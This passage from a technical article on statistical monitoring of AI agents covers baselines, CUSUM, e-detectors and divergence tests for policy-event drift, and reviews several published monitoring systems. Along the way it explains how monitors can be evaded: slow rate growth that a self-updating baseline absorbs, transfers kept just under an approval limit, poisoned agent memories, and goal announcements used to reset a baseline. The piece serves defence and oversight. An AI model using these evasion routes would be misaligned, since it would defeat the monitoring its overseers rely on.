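| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 4.0 | 1.1 to 8.8 |
| 500 | 6 | 12 | 1/3 | 6.7 | 3.2 to 11.4 |
| 2,000 | 24 | 12 | 2/3 | 9.3 | 6.2 to 13.1 |
| 7,000 | 84 | 12 | 7/8 | 11.0 | 8.8 to 13.4 |

The estimate moves because the prior has a fixed weight while the agent's record keeps growing. The fleet prior counts as 1,000 imaginary tasks with 4 events, so after 500 real tasks it is still two-thirds of the evidence. After 7,000 real tasks with 84 events, it is only an eighth, and the estimate is 88/8 = 11 events per 1,000 tasks. The prior also keeps the baseline above zero. An agent with no events in its first 500 tasks gets an estimate of 4/1.5, or about 2.7 per 1,000, which is sensible because an average agent has about a 14% chance of such a start.

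To fit the prior, the company estimates the mean m and variance v of its established agents' true rates and sets a = m²/v and b = m/v. Raw rates vary more than true rates because they include chance, so the company has to subtract the variance due to chance from the variance of the raw rates to get v. If every established agent had done 1,000 tasks, chance would add 4 to the true variance of 4. Without the subtraction, the company would get b = 0.5, and its prior would count for only 500 tasks.

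The quality of the prior depends on the group of agents used to fit it, and the best group does similar work under the same monitors. For example, if refund agents usually trigger 12 events per 1,000 tasks and the whole fleet averages 4, a new refund agent with a rate of 12 is ordinary, but comparing it with the fleet would make its rate look three times the normal one. A very narrow group may contain too few agents to fit a prior, in which case a broader group with a weaker prior is probably better.

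An accurate estimate of an agent's usual rate can still be a bad baseline. After 7,000 tasks, the company knows that this agent's usual rate is about 11, and any later test for drift will use 11 as the normal rate. If an attacker's instructions were in the agent's prompt from the first day, the baseline includes their effects. A person should therefore read a sample of a new agent's events before accepting its first baseline, and the company should compare the agent's rate with its group's as well as with its own past rate.

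### Fixed and self-updating baselines

A company can keep an agent's baseline fixed or update it as the agent's behaviour changes. AWS favours updating it. It lists a baseline set once at deployment among its "anti-patterns", and warns that a fixed baseline will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It suggests weekly rolling windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

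The trouble with a baseline that follows the agent is that it can follow the agent anywhere. Take one that gives 10% of its weight to each new week:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × this week's rate

Suppose the agent's event rate grows by 5% a week. At first the rate grows faster than the baseline, but as the gap widens, each update raises the baseline by more, until the baseline is also growing by 5% a week. From then on, with rate R and baseline B, 1.05B = 0.9B + 0.1R, so R/B stays at 1.5. An alarm set at double the baseline never sounds, even though the rate grows about 12.6-fold in a year. If the baseline were fixed at the starting rate, the alarm would sound in week 15.

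| Week | Events per 1,000 tasks | Ratio to fixed baseline | Self-updating baseline | Ratio to self-updating baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 26 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| 52 | 50.6 | 12.6 | 33.7 | 1.5 |

At 500 tasks a day, Agent A would rise from 14 events a week to about 177. A week with unusually many events might trigger the alarm by chance, but the underlying rate would never be high enough to trigger it.

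If an agent's violation rate grows steadily, the ratio of each new week's rate to the previous baseline settles at 1 + g/w, where g is the weekly growth and w is the weight the baseline gives to the new week. With w at 10%, growth of 10% a week or less never triggers an alarm set at double the baseline. A plain average of the previous four weeks is even worse, because at 5% weekly growth the ratio settles at only 1.13. An attacker who understands this can deliberately raise the rate slowly enough to avoid the alarm, but the rate can also rise that slowly by accident.

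A more sophisticated model from public health would not help. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes the UK Health Security Agency's system, which fits a trend to the logarithm of the expected count over five years. Growth of 5% a week is a straight line on that scale, so with enough data the model would predict it almost exactly. Fitting a trend makes sense for a disease that gradually becomes more common, but the company wants to notice a steady rise in an agent's policy events.

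The British system does have one feature worth copying. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak doesn't raise the baseline for the next one. A week 4 standard deviations above expectation counts about a sixteenth as much as an ordinary week. But Enki and colleagues report that an earlier British algorithm raised too many false alarms, mainly because it discounted high weeks too heavily and used too few weeks of data. If a company discards every bad week, its baseline will describe only the agent's good weeks. For agents, a reviewer's verdict is a better reason to exclude a week than a high count alone.

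*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift monitor that compares prompts with a stored set of example texts. Users label each alert as true or false, and the software uses the labels to propose a new set. It tests the old and new sets on the same evaluation before switching, to catch updates that make detection worse. The design is sensible, but the thresholds come from only 100 synthetic prompts. The paper's estimate that asking users to label borderline cases first would cut the work tenfold has not been tested on users.

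A company should keep both kinds of baseline. The self-updating one is better for detecting a sudden change in an agent whose work has gradually evolved, and the fixed one is better for detecting slow growth. Keeping both means two comparisons per agent, two chances of a false alarm, and a person to decide what happens each time an agent legitimately outgrows its fixed baseline. If each of 1,000 agents needs that decision once a quarter, that is about 77 decisions a week, or 19 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Comparing the two baselines with each other would take less work. In the 5%-a-week example, the self-updating baseline reaches double the fixed one in week 23, eight weeks later than the rate does, but this comparison causes fewer false alarms because the self-updating baseline is smoothed.

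### Baselines for each kind of task

An agent's overall rate can change simply because its mix of tasks changes. Suppose Agent A produces 2 events per 1,000 tasks when it answers invoice questions and 10 per 1,000 when it processes refunds. If three-quarters of its tasks are invoice questions, its overall rate is 4 per 1,000. If three-quarters become refunds, the rate doubles to 8, although the agent handles each kind of task as before. A change in the mix can also hide a change in the agent's behavior. If the refunds stop, the overall rate should fall from 4 to 2, so if it stays at 4, the agent's rate on invoice questions has doubled.

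To fix this, the company estimates a separate baseline for each kind of task, multiplies each baseline by the number of tasks of that kind, and adds the results to get the expected count. On a day with 125 invoice questions and 375 refunds, Agent A's expected count is 0.25 + 3.75 = 4 events, so observing 4 would be no reason for concern.

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a wider range of behaviour. It proposes a framework, developed at the bank Barclays, for controlling agents while they run. For each goal an agent pursues, the framework records how often the agent uses each tool, which types of event occur and in what sequences. It then looks for changes in behaviour while the goal stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent's goal is still "portfolio optimization" but the sizes of its positions keep departing from their usual pattern.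 The framework would monitor the agent more closely and limit its position sizes until a person has reviewed it.

MI9 compares tool use with the baseline using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of proportions are. Its usual scale runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap. A shift from 80% reads and 20% writes to 60% reads and 40% writes scores about 0.035. For continuous quantities such as response times, MI9 uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks old and new values together to check whether the new ones tend to be higher or lower.

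If an agent could change its own baseline by announcing a new goal, it would be easy to hijack without detection. MI9 therefore adopts a new baseline only when the agent's behaviour and outside context match the announcement, while continuing to monitor for manipulated goals. Most companies have a simpler way to choose a baseline, because the task type is usually available from the system that assigns the work. Similarly, Help Net Security reports that to judge an agent's access to a system, a security team may need to know what someone asked the agent to do and whose permissions it used.

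The evidence for MI9 is weak. Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.81% across 1,033 scenarios, but they used a language model to generate the scenarios and the agents' logs, and a model from the same family to judge the results. The figure also covers MI9's six components together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the goal-aware baselines. They acknowledge that the framework needs testing in live production.

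Separate baselines also leave less data for each estimate. Four weeks of Agent A's work give about 21 events on invoice questions and 35 on refunds, which is enough for two rough estimates. Split across twenty kinds of task, the same 56 events would average fewer than 3 each. The Gamma prior helps here too, with all agents that process refunds as the comparison group for refunds. MI9 proposes a similar approach for goals with little history, which is to use a baseline from similar goals when one exists, and otherwise to start with conservative thresholds and refine them as data arrive.

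### Starting a new baseline after a change

A new model, a rewritten prompt, an added tool or an edited skill can suddenly change an agent's event rate, so that the old baseline no longer describes the agent. But automatically resetting the baseline after every change would be dangerous, because if the change made the agent worse, its worse behaviour would become the new baseline.

It is better to keep the old baseline until someone has compared the agent before and after the change and read a sample of the new events. If the new behaviour is acceptable, the old record can serve as a weak prior. For example, scaling Agent A's 60 events in 15,000 tasks down to the weight of 1,000 tasks gives 4 events, or a Gamma prior with shape 4 and rate 1. If a new model then produces 28 events in its first 3,500 tasks, the estimate is 32/4.5, or 7.1 events per 1,000 tasks. With the old record at full weight,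 the estimate would be 88/18.5, or 4.8, and the baseline would lag behind the new model's rate for months.

A company can also replay the same tasks on the old and new versions before release. A single replay of each can mislead, because a language model may give different answers to identical prompts. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues that nobody can tell a real effect from noise without first measuring this variation. So the company should run the old version several times to see how much its event count varies before comparing it with the new one.

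Skills are harder to keep track of than models. A skill is a text file that tells an agent how to do a particular job, and people, other programs and the agent itself may all edit it. A version hash like KYA's shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, June 2026) presents a way to score the edits. The method uses a text embedding model, which turns a document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It embeds the file before and after an edit, subtracts one list from the other, and keeps only the direction of the difference, d. A regression on labelled examples learns a direction w for one trait, in this case a tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords. The score of a new edit is d · w + b, where b is a constant, and a positive score means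 the edit makes the skill more data-seeking.

To test the method, Leshin and colleagues took 63 public skills from one repository and created edited versions that clearly strengthened or weakened the trait. Five skills received one edit of each kind, which made 68 pairs. The researchers labelled some pairs from −1 to +1 themselves and had Claude Opus 4.6 label the rest, then checked and corrected its labels. They scored each pair with a model fitted to the other 67. The method got the direction right for 62 pairs (91.2%), and its ranking of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with the labels, where 1 is a perfect match. All six errors had scores close to zero. Keyword rules got 63.2% of the directions right, and GPT-5.4, asked directly, got all of them.

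The perfect result for GPT-5.4 makes the embedding method hard to recommend as the main check. Leshin and colleagues argue that their embedding method is fast and auditable and always gives the same score for the same edit. Those are real advantages for constant monitoring, but a company deciding whether to re-baseline an agent can usually have a language model read the edit. Every edit in the sample was meant to change the trait, whereas most real edits are routine, so the results don't show how often either method would flag harmless ones. The researchers also didn't measure whether agents with the edited skills triggered more policy events.

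In a test on a working agent, the system gave its highest score to an edit that added remote login and the creation of virtual machines. Such an edit is a good reason to review the agent and probably to start a new baseline. The proposed method for combining skill scores into one figure for the agent needs more care, because it weights each skill by how often the agent uses it. A skill with a 90% chance of causing a violation, used once in every 1,000 calls alongside otherwise safe skills, would give the agent a risk of only about 0.2%. For deciding whether to start a new baseline, the highest score among the edited skills is a better guide than the weighted figure.

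## Detecting drift from the baseline

With a baseline of 2 events a day for Agent A, the company can check each day whether the latest counts still fit. A more sensitive check catches drift earlier but raises more *false alarms*, meaning alarms while the agent's rate is unchanged. Statisticians measure this trade-off with the *average run length*, the average number of days until an alarm. It should be long while the agent stays at its old rate, because every alarm is then false, and short once the rate has risen, because it is then the delay before the company finds out.

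### A limit on the daily count

The simplest check is a control limit on each day's count, traditionally three standard deviations above the mean. Under the Poisson model, Agent A's daily count has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The limit is 2 + 3 × 1.41 = 6.2, so a day with 7 or more events raises an alarm.

At the old rate, the chance of 7 or more events is 0.45% a day, so Agent A causes a false alarm about once in 220 days. That sounds rare, but a fleet of 1,000 such agents would produce 4 or 5 false alarms every day. At the doubled rate the chance is only 11% a day, so detection takes about 9 days on average, and in one case in ten it takes more than 20. Moving the limit improves one figure at the expense of the other:

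| Alarm at | Days between false alarms, one agent | False alarms a day, 1,000 agents | Average days to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 events | 19 | 53 | 2.7 |
| 6 events | 60 | 17 | 4.7 |
| 7 events | 221 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 8 events | 912 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 9 events | 4,200 | 0.2 | 47 |

These figures depend on the Poisson model. With the bursty counts described earlier, which have a variance of 8, a limit of 7 would produce about 73 false alarms a day across the fleet instead of 4 or 5.

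### Adding up small excesses

A daily limit ignores everything that happened before today. Six days in a row with 3 to 5 events would be strong evidence of a doubled rate, but none of those days would reach a limit of 7. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, carries the evidence over from one day to the next.

To see how much evidence a day provides, compare the probability of its count x at the doubled rate with the probability at the old rate. The ratio is

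(e^(−4) 4^x / x!) ÷ (e^(−2) 2^x / x!) = e^(−2) 2^x

Its logarithm is x ln 2 − 2, which is positive when x is above 2/ln 2 = 2.89 and negative when x is below it. For any old mean μ₀ and new mean μ₁, the break-even count is

k = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ln(μ₁/μ₀)

This is CUSUM's *reference value*. For Agent A it is (4 − 2)/ln(4/2) = 2.89. Each day the company adds the count to a running sum, subtracts 2.89, and resets the sum to zero if it has become negative:

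S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 2.89)

Without the reset, a quiet month would build up a large negative sum, and a later rise would have to cancel it before anyone noticed. Suppose Agent A's next six daily counts are 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 and 5:

| Day | Events | Events minus 2.89 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.11 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.11 | 4.44 |
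| 5 | 4 | 1.11 | 5.55 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.11 | 7.66 |

With a threshold of 7, the alarm sounds on day six. That threshold is only an illustration until someone works out its run lengths. Knoth, in *pois.cusum.arl*, documents a function in the R statistical language that does so by treating the sum as a Markov chain, a system that moves between a fixed set of values with known probabilities. Rounding Agent A's reference value up to 3 makes the chain small, because the sum then takes only whole values. The table gives the solution, assuming that the sum is at zero when the rate doubles:

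| Method | Days between false alarms, one agent | False alarms a day, 1,000 agents | Average days to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit of 7 | 221 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 188 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| CUSUM, threshold 6 | 412 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| CUSUM, threshold 7 | 894 | 1.1 | 7.2 |

At a threshold of 7, CUSUM raises a quarter as many false alarms as the daily limit and detects the doubled rate almost two days sooner. Raising the threshold by one point roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds about a day to the detection delay. A threshold of 10 would therefore give the whole fleet about one false alarm every nine days, with a detection delay of about ten days.

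The daily limit is still better at detecting large jumps quickly. If an attacker pushes Agent A to 10 events a day, the chance of an alarm on the first day is 87% with a daily limit of 7 and 54% with the CUSUM at threshold 7. Running both makes sense, as long as the company counts the false alarms from both.

Drift is harder to detect in agents that rarely violate policy. In a worked design from R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1*, the count averages 0.52 a day, and the target is one false alarm in 500 days with detection within 7 days on average. The design can meet that target only if the rate triples, to about 1.56 a day. It uses a reference value of 0.948, which the formula above also gives, and a threshold of 3.832.

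General advice on thresholds usually assumes one monitored process. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* suggests yellow, orange and red alerts at run lengths of 20, 50 and 100 observations, with an immediate response to a red alert. For 1,000 agents with one observation a day each, these levels would produce about 10 false red alerts and 50 false yellow alerts a day. It is better to decide how many false alarms reviewers can handle across the fleet and set the threshold from that number. Knoth's *pois.cusum.crit* describes a function that finds the smallest threshold whose run length meets a given target.

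The reference value for detecting a doubling is 1.44 times the expected count, so it has to change with the number of tasks. On a day when Agent A handles 1,000 tasks, its expected count is 4 and its reference value is 5.8. If a company kept subtracting 2.89 during a busy week, it would mistake the increase in workload for drift.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An ordinary significance test has a 5% false alarm rate for one look at the data. If the company repeats the test every morning, it will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in pipelines where a language model judges the outputs of an AI system. The usual practice, a repeated z-test on recent scores, raised false alarms on 75% of streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. A test built on an *e-process* raised them on about 3%. It detected the real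 changes in 97% of runs on the first dataset and 83% to 100% on the second. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, also controlled false alarms but missed a subtle change.

An e-process is easiest to understand as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets every day that Agent A's rate has doubled. Each day his money is multiplied by e^(−2) 2^x, the factor from the CUSUM derivation, so a day with 2 events turns $1 into 54 cents and a day with 5 events turns it into $4.33. If the rate is still 2, these bets are fair, and his expected winnings are zero whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop. An e-process is any non-negative total whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If it reaches 20, the company has evidence at the 5% level, even if it has checked every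 hour for a year.

An e-process that starts on the agent's first day is poor at detecting a later change. If Agent A had exactly 2 events a day for a month, the gambler's dollar would shrink to about a millionth of a cent, and he would need a long winning streak to recover. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process every day. In the betting picture, a new gambler arrives each morning with $1. The company can watch either the total of all the gamblers' money or the richest gambler's money:

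total: M_n = L_n (M_{n−1} + 1)

richest: M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1)

Here L_n is day n's factor and M_0 is zero. The second formula is CUSUM in another form, since raising 2 to the power of the CUSUM value gives the richest gambler's money. A CUSUM threshold of 7 corresponds to 2⁷, or $128.

Both are *e-detectors*, meaning that as long as nothing has changed, their expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of days elapsed by then. This holds because the gamblers bring in only $1 a day and the bets are fair. If the company raises an alarm when the total reaches $128, the expected total at a false alarm is at least $128, so the expected number of days until that alarm is at least 128. Shin and colleagues prove this for any e-detector and any threshold.

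The same $128 limit carries the same guarantee if the company watches the richest gambler instead, but the guarantee is loose, because the Markov chain gave 894 days for the rounded version of that rule. The guarantee is tighter for the total. With fair bets, the expected number of days until an alarm equals the expected total at the alarm, which is above $128 only because the last day's winnings usually push the total past the limit. A company that trusts its Poisson model should use the exact calculation. The guarantee is more useful when no simple model fits. In that case, Shin and colleagues recommend the total, because it reaches a given limit sooner with the same guarantee. A company that wanted an average of at least 220 days between false alarms would set the limit at $220. After the six days in the CUSUM example, the total is $369 and the richest gambler has $206, so only the total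 raises an alarm.

E-detectors can work with few assumptions about the data. Shin and colleagues used one to look for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from only the points margin of each game. They assumed that no margin exceeded 80 points, but did not assume a particular distribution or a constant variance. They limited false alarms to at most one per 1,000 games on average, and the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

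The company also doesn't know whether a drifting agent's rate will rise to 3 events a day or to 8. It can run an e-detector for each possible rate and average them, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, describes the same approach and notes that the number of detectors needed depends on the alarm threshold and how far apart the old and new behaviour are.

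The guarantee covers repeated looks at one agent, but it doesn't correct for the number of agents. With 1,000 agents and a limit of one false alarm per agent every 1,000 days on average, the company could get one false alarm a day. The guarantee also assumes that the baseline is right. Four weeks of data put Agent A's rate anywhere from 3.0 to 5.2 per 1,000 tasks, or up to 2.6 events a day. If the true rate is 2.6 and the gamblers bet against 2, they win on average even without drift. Betting against 2.6 restores the guarantee but raises the reference value to 3.25 and slows detection.

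Neither the basketball test nor *Who Drifted* used policy events, so the case for using e-detectors to monitor agents rests on the mathematics. The area is also still developing. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (October 2026) proposes a gambler that learns from past observations how the data may have shifted. According to its related-work section, no earlier e-detector method covered the basic task of monitoring a single stream of unstructured data, such as text. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the change worth detecting may be in how each output depends on earlier ones, which a comparison of daily averages can miss.

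### Changes in the mix of events

An agent's mix of policy events can drift while the total stays the same. Suppose Agent A normally has 2 policy events a day, of which 70% are refused permissions, 20% are out-of-scope calls and 10% are data leaks. If the shares shift to 50%, 20% and 30% at the same daily rate, data leaks have tripled, but a CUSUM on the total would not detect the change.

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures the difference between a recent mix p and a baseline mix q:

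D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log₂(p(i)/q(i))

The sum runs over the event types. The result, measured in bits, is 0 when the two mixes are identical and about 0.23 in this example. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence in MI9, it has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if an event type appears that the baseline never contained. In practice, users avoid infinite values by adding a small artificial count to every event type.

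How strongly 0.23 bits suggests drift depends on the number of recent events. With 60 events, the divergence would stay below about 0.07 bits 95% of the time by chance alone, so 0.23 would be clear evidence of drift. With 14 events, the number in an ordinary week, that limit would be about 0.3 bits, and the tripled leaks could be due to chance. Policy events are usually too rare for this test to work quickly, but tool calls are plentiful.

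RiskGate, the system in Marín and Chaudhary's *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), applies the test separately to the last 200 tool calls and the last 300 transaction outcomes, comparing each set with its own baseline. For each, it simulates 5,000 windows from the baseline and sets the limit at the divergence that only a small share of them exceed. It blocks an action when the drift exceeds the limit.

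Because either channel can raise an alarm, two tests at 1% each would give a false-alarm rate of nearly 2%. RiskGate therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With the default of 1%, each channel is tested at 0.5%, and the combined rate stays within 1% even if the channels are correlated.

The correction accounts for testing two channels, but not for repeating the tests over time. Agent A makes 2,000 tool calls a day, enough for ten separate windows of 200. With a 0.5% false alarm rate per window, the tool channel alone has about a 5% chance each day of raising at least one false alarm. Across 1,000 such agents, that would mean about 50 false alarms a day, and checking after every call would add more. Since RiskGate blocks on drift, each false alarm could stop legitimate work.

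A divergence test also misses attacks that keep the mix of actions normal. In one of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination to stay below a $5,000 approval limit. After four transfers the divergence is 0.0018 bits, far below the test's limit of 0.085. A separate rule about sequences of transfers catches the fifth.

### RiskGate's forecasts and its tighten-only rule

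RiskGate also forecasts when an agent will cross a limit. It measures how far three quantities are from their limits: behavioural drift, differences in block rates between groups of customers, and the stability of its own threshold-setting. It combines these distances into an index, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It then fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and extends the line to zero.

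An example from Marín and Chaudhary shows the weakness of forecasting from an average. A loan agent gradually starts to block minority applicants more often than others. After 300 applications, the index forecasts trouble in another 1,219, but at the current trend the agent would cross the fairness limit after about 181 more. The forecast is late because the other two quantities are healthy and raise the average. Marín and Chaudhary call such late forecasts conservative, but predicting trouble too late is an error in the unsafe direction. RiskGate also tracks each limit separately, and Marín and Chaudhary suggest a separate forecast for each one, which would fix the problem.

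When the index falls too low, RiskGate's controller automatically tightens its limits, or stops the agent if there is no room left to tighten. The controller can recommend relaxing the limits, but a person has to approve the change. Marín and Chaudhary include this rule because an attacker could otherwise provoke the system into relaxing its limits and then work within the looser ones. The reasoning is sound, but tightening a limit brings the agent's current behaviour closer to it, which lowers the index even if the agent has not changed. One adjustment can therefore trigger the next, and only a person can break the cycle. A slower component that learns thresholds from past outcomes is exempt from the rule and can still reduce restrictions.

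RiskGate exists as software, but Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates, false-positive rates or response times. They work through their examples by putting assumed numbers into the equations, and leave empirical evaluation to later work.

### How often agents really drift

Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) is the usual source for claims that agents get worse over time. It reports on 847 simulated workflows, in which detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, which also needed more human interventions per task (0.98, compared with 0.31). These results depend on the rate of decline that Rath built into his model of how agents might behave.

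The paper also has problems as a simulation. Rath combines 12 measures into a stability index and says that drift begins when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. But in the results, detectable drift begins below 0.85, and this higher threshold makes the onset look earlier. The baseline is the first 20 interactions, and each window covers 50. A quarter of the onsets came before interaction 52, when the window would still contain nearly all of the baseline period. Parts of the discussion refer to financial services data and 18-month observation windows, which could lead readers to think Rath followed real deployments.

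Marín and Chaudhary mistakenly use Rath's 73-interaction figure as one of two sources of "observed data" for their claim that agents can become unsafe within hundreds of operations. They conclude that agent degradation is "an empirically observed phenomenon", although they also describe Rath's workflows as simulated.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) tested a drift monitor on 17 simulated agents. The monitor flagged all seven agents with artificial drift and none of the other ten. But the artificial drift was large, between 3.3 and 8.3 times the alarm threshold. With a different method of setting the threshold, the monitor had flagged three of the ten agents without artificial drift.

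None of this establishes how often or how quickly deployed agents drift. Agents can change when their developers update models and prompts. But the claim that an unmodified agent gradually gets worse over some number of interactions still needs evidence from real logs. Until then, a company should set its thresholds from its own data and the number of alarms it can review, not from a figure such as 73 interactions.

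### Finding the cause of an alarm

A correct alarm shows only that the rate or the mix has changed. The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change, which probably began just after the last day the sum was zero. If Agent A's sum was last zero the day before day one and the alarm sounds on day six, the reviewer should look for changes made about six days ago.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
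| Different tasks | Recalculate the expected count from the recent mix of tasks |
| A changed monitor | Run stored actions from before the alarm through the current monitor |
| A new model or prompt | Replay the same tasks on the old and new versions, several times each |
| A changed memory | Replay the task with one memory altered |
| An attack | Read the events for planted instructions, unusual targets and stolen credentials |

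Rerunning the monitor on stored actions is a good test of the monitor because the agent's behavior is fixed. If last month's actions produced 60 events at the time and produce 110 now, the monitor has become stricter. *Who Drifted* addresses the same problem in evaluation, where a score can fall because of a change in the system or in the model that judges it.

The order of checks should depend on the agent's access. For an agent that can move money, reviewers should rule out an attack first, even if a changed rule is a more likely cause of the drift. Finding a harmless change doesn't rule out an attack, because both can happen in the same week.

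Memory is the hardest cause to trace. Many agents store notes from past work and retrieve a few for each new task, so one bad note can affect hundreds of tasks while the model and the prompt stay the same. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "memory drift" for changes in an agent's behavior caused by a misleading or malicious memory. In the paper's example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, and another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, so a reviewer reading them would suspect the wrong one.

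To find the cause, DriftGuard restores the agent to its state just before an action and lets it continue twice, once with its original memories and once after a language model has rewritten one memory to remove any harmful instruction and keep the ordinary facts. The tools, environment and random seed are the same in both runs. DriftGuard then records whether the rewrite changed the action, stopped an attack, prevented a violation or let the agent complete its task. It repeats the comparison and decides each of these outcomes by majority vote.

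This is too slow to do before every action, since five memories require five extra replays. Pan and colleagues therefore use the results to train a model that estimates each memory's risk in a single pass, without replays. They report that it identifies harmful memories accurately and is fast enough for live use.

The slow version may be more useful for diagnosis after an alarm, because the reviewer has time and wants to know what caused specific events. If Agent A logs 28 events in the week of the alarm and retrieves five memories for each, one round takes 28 original runs and 140 altered ones. Running these is practical if the company has saved the agent's state before each action, which an ordinary event log does not include. If two memories contain the same bad instruction, rewriting only one may change nothing, so both will look harmless. A reviewer who suspects memory but cannot trace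 the problem to a single one should replay the task with all the retrieved memories removed.

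## Turning violations and drift into a score

Tracing the cause of an alarm can take days, and in the meantime the company has to decide how far to trust the agent. A scoring rule bases that decision on the log. Four published systems give enough detail to work out roughly what their rules do: KYA, AgentCap, SAFEFLOW and DynaTrust. They differ in whether good behaviour counts, how long a violation matters, and whether a data leak is treated as worse than a refused request. None scores an agent against its own baseline.

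### KYA's 24-hour score

KYA keeps two runtime scores. One rises with misbehaviour, and Quadri calculates it from the events in a window, 24 hours by default:

runtime score = min(50, Σ w_s log₂(1 + c_s))

Here c_s is the number of events of type s and w_s is that type's weight. One event adds w_s points, three add a total of 2w_s, and seven add a total of 3w_s, so each further doubling of the count adds about w_s.

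Quadri says the formula rewards breadth over depth. In his example, an agent with one out-of-scope call and one data leak looks more suspicious than an agent with ten out-of-scope calls. This holds only if a leak weighs more than 2.46 times as much as an out-of-scope call. If an out-of-scope call has weight w, ten of them score w log₂ 11, or 3.46w, while one call and one leak score w plus the leak's weight. With equal weights, the ten calls would score higher, at 3.46w compared with 2w.

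KYA's separate trust score deducts 10 points for a leak, 3 for an out-of-scope call and 2 for a refused permission. If the weights here have the same ratio, the claim is true, and it takes 20 out-of-scope calls to outweigh one leak plus one out-of-scope call. But on the same assumption, one out-of-scope call plus one refusal scores only 5, against 10.4 for ten out-of-scope calls. The severity of the leak therefore decides Quadri's example. Breadth does raise the score when the number of events is the same. Ten events of one type score 3.46w, while five each of two equally weighted types score 5.17w.

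Because the window is short, an agent that leaks customer data on Monday morning can have a runtime score of zero by Tuesday afternoon.

KYA adds the runtime score to a static score, which uses the agent's definition to estimate what the agent could do. The static score starts at 5 points and adds, for example, 4 for each tool that can change data, 15 for handling personal data and 30 for running without human oversight. Some combinations of traits then multiply the sum, by at most 2 in total. For example, the multiplier is 1.5 for an agent that can run code and accepts input from users. KYA caps the result at 100 and calls it low up to 29, medium up to 59, high up to 84, and critical from 85.

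Adding the static and runtime scores can obscure misbehavior. Quadri's sanctions-screening agent has a static score of 34, so the maximum runtime score of 50 would leave it at 84, one point short of critical. An agent with a static score of 100 can keep violating policies without changing its total. A well-behaved agent with a static score of 77 gets a higher total than one with a static score of 20 and the maximum runtime score. A company that wants to find misbehaving agents should keep the two scores separate and use the static score to decide how seriously to take the runtime score.

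Quadri's worked examples also don't always follow his rules. He gives a loan-review agent a score of 77 twice, once with 30 points for having no human oversight and once with 10 points for partial oversight. He labels a clinical agent critical with a score of 84. Anyone who adopts KYA should check scores by running the code.

### KYA's trust score

An agent is "trusted" at 75 points or more, "neutral" from 40 up to 75, "risky" from 15 up to 40, and "blocked" below 15. A new agent starts at 50, so it is neutral. Four out-of-scope calls would lower its score to 38, making it risky. A single attempt to reach another customer's account would also make it risky, at 35, while one data leak would leave it neutral, at 40.

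In an example on the PyPI page, an agent can change a budget only if its trust score is at least 45. Two out-of-scope calls or a single policy violation would lock out a new agent. Quadri keeps the 24-hour score out of KYA's gating decisions so that earlier misbehaviour doesn't block legitimate later actions. A gate based on trust can block such actions, although a company may well accept that for a sensitive action.

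Trust recovers with time, so the speed of recovery determines which ordinary agents are blocked. Suppose an agent regains 5 points a day. Agent A has 2 events a day, and if both are refused permissions, it loses 4 points, which the daily recovery covers. Agent C has 12 refused permissions a day across 5,000 tasks, so it loses 24 points. Its score would fall from 50 to 31 on the first day and to 12 on the second, and KYA would class it as blocked, even though it has fewer events per task than Agent A.

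An agent that does nothing would also recover as quickly as one that completes thousands of clean tasks. Tying recovery to clean tasks would fix both problems. At 0.01 points per clean task, Agent A would still regain about 5 points a day, while Agent C would regain about 50.

### AgentCap's proportional rule

AgentCap does count clean work. It is an authorisation system, described by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, that issues a short-lived permission for each tool call. Every agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which changes after each outcome:

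normal outcome: t′ = t + r(1 − t)

anomalous outcome: t′ = t(1 − d)

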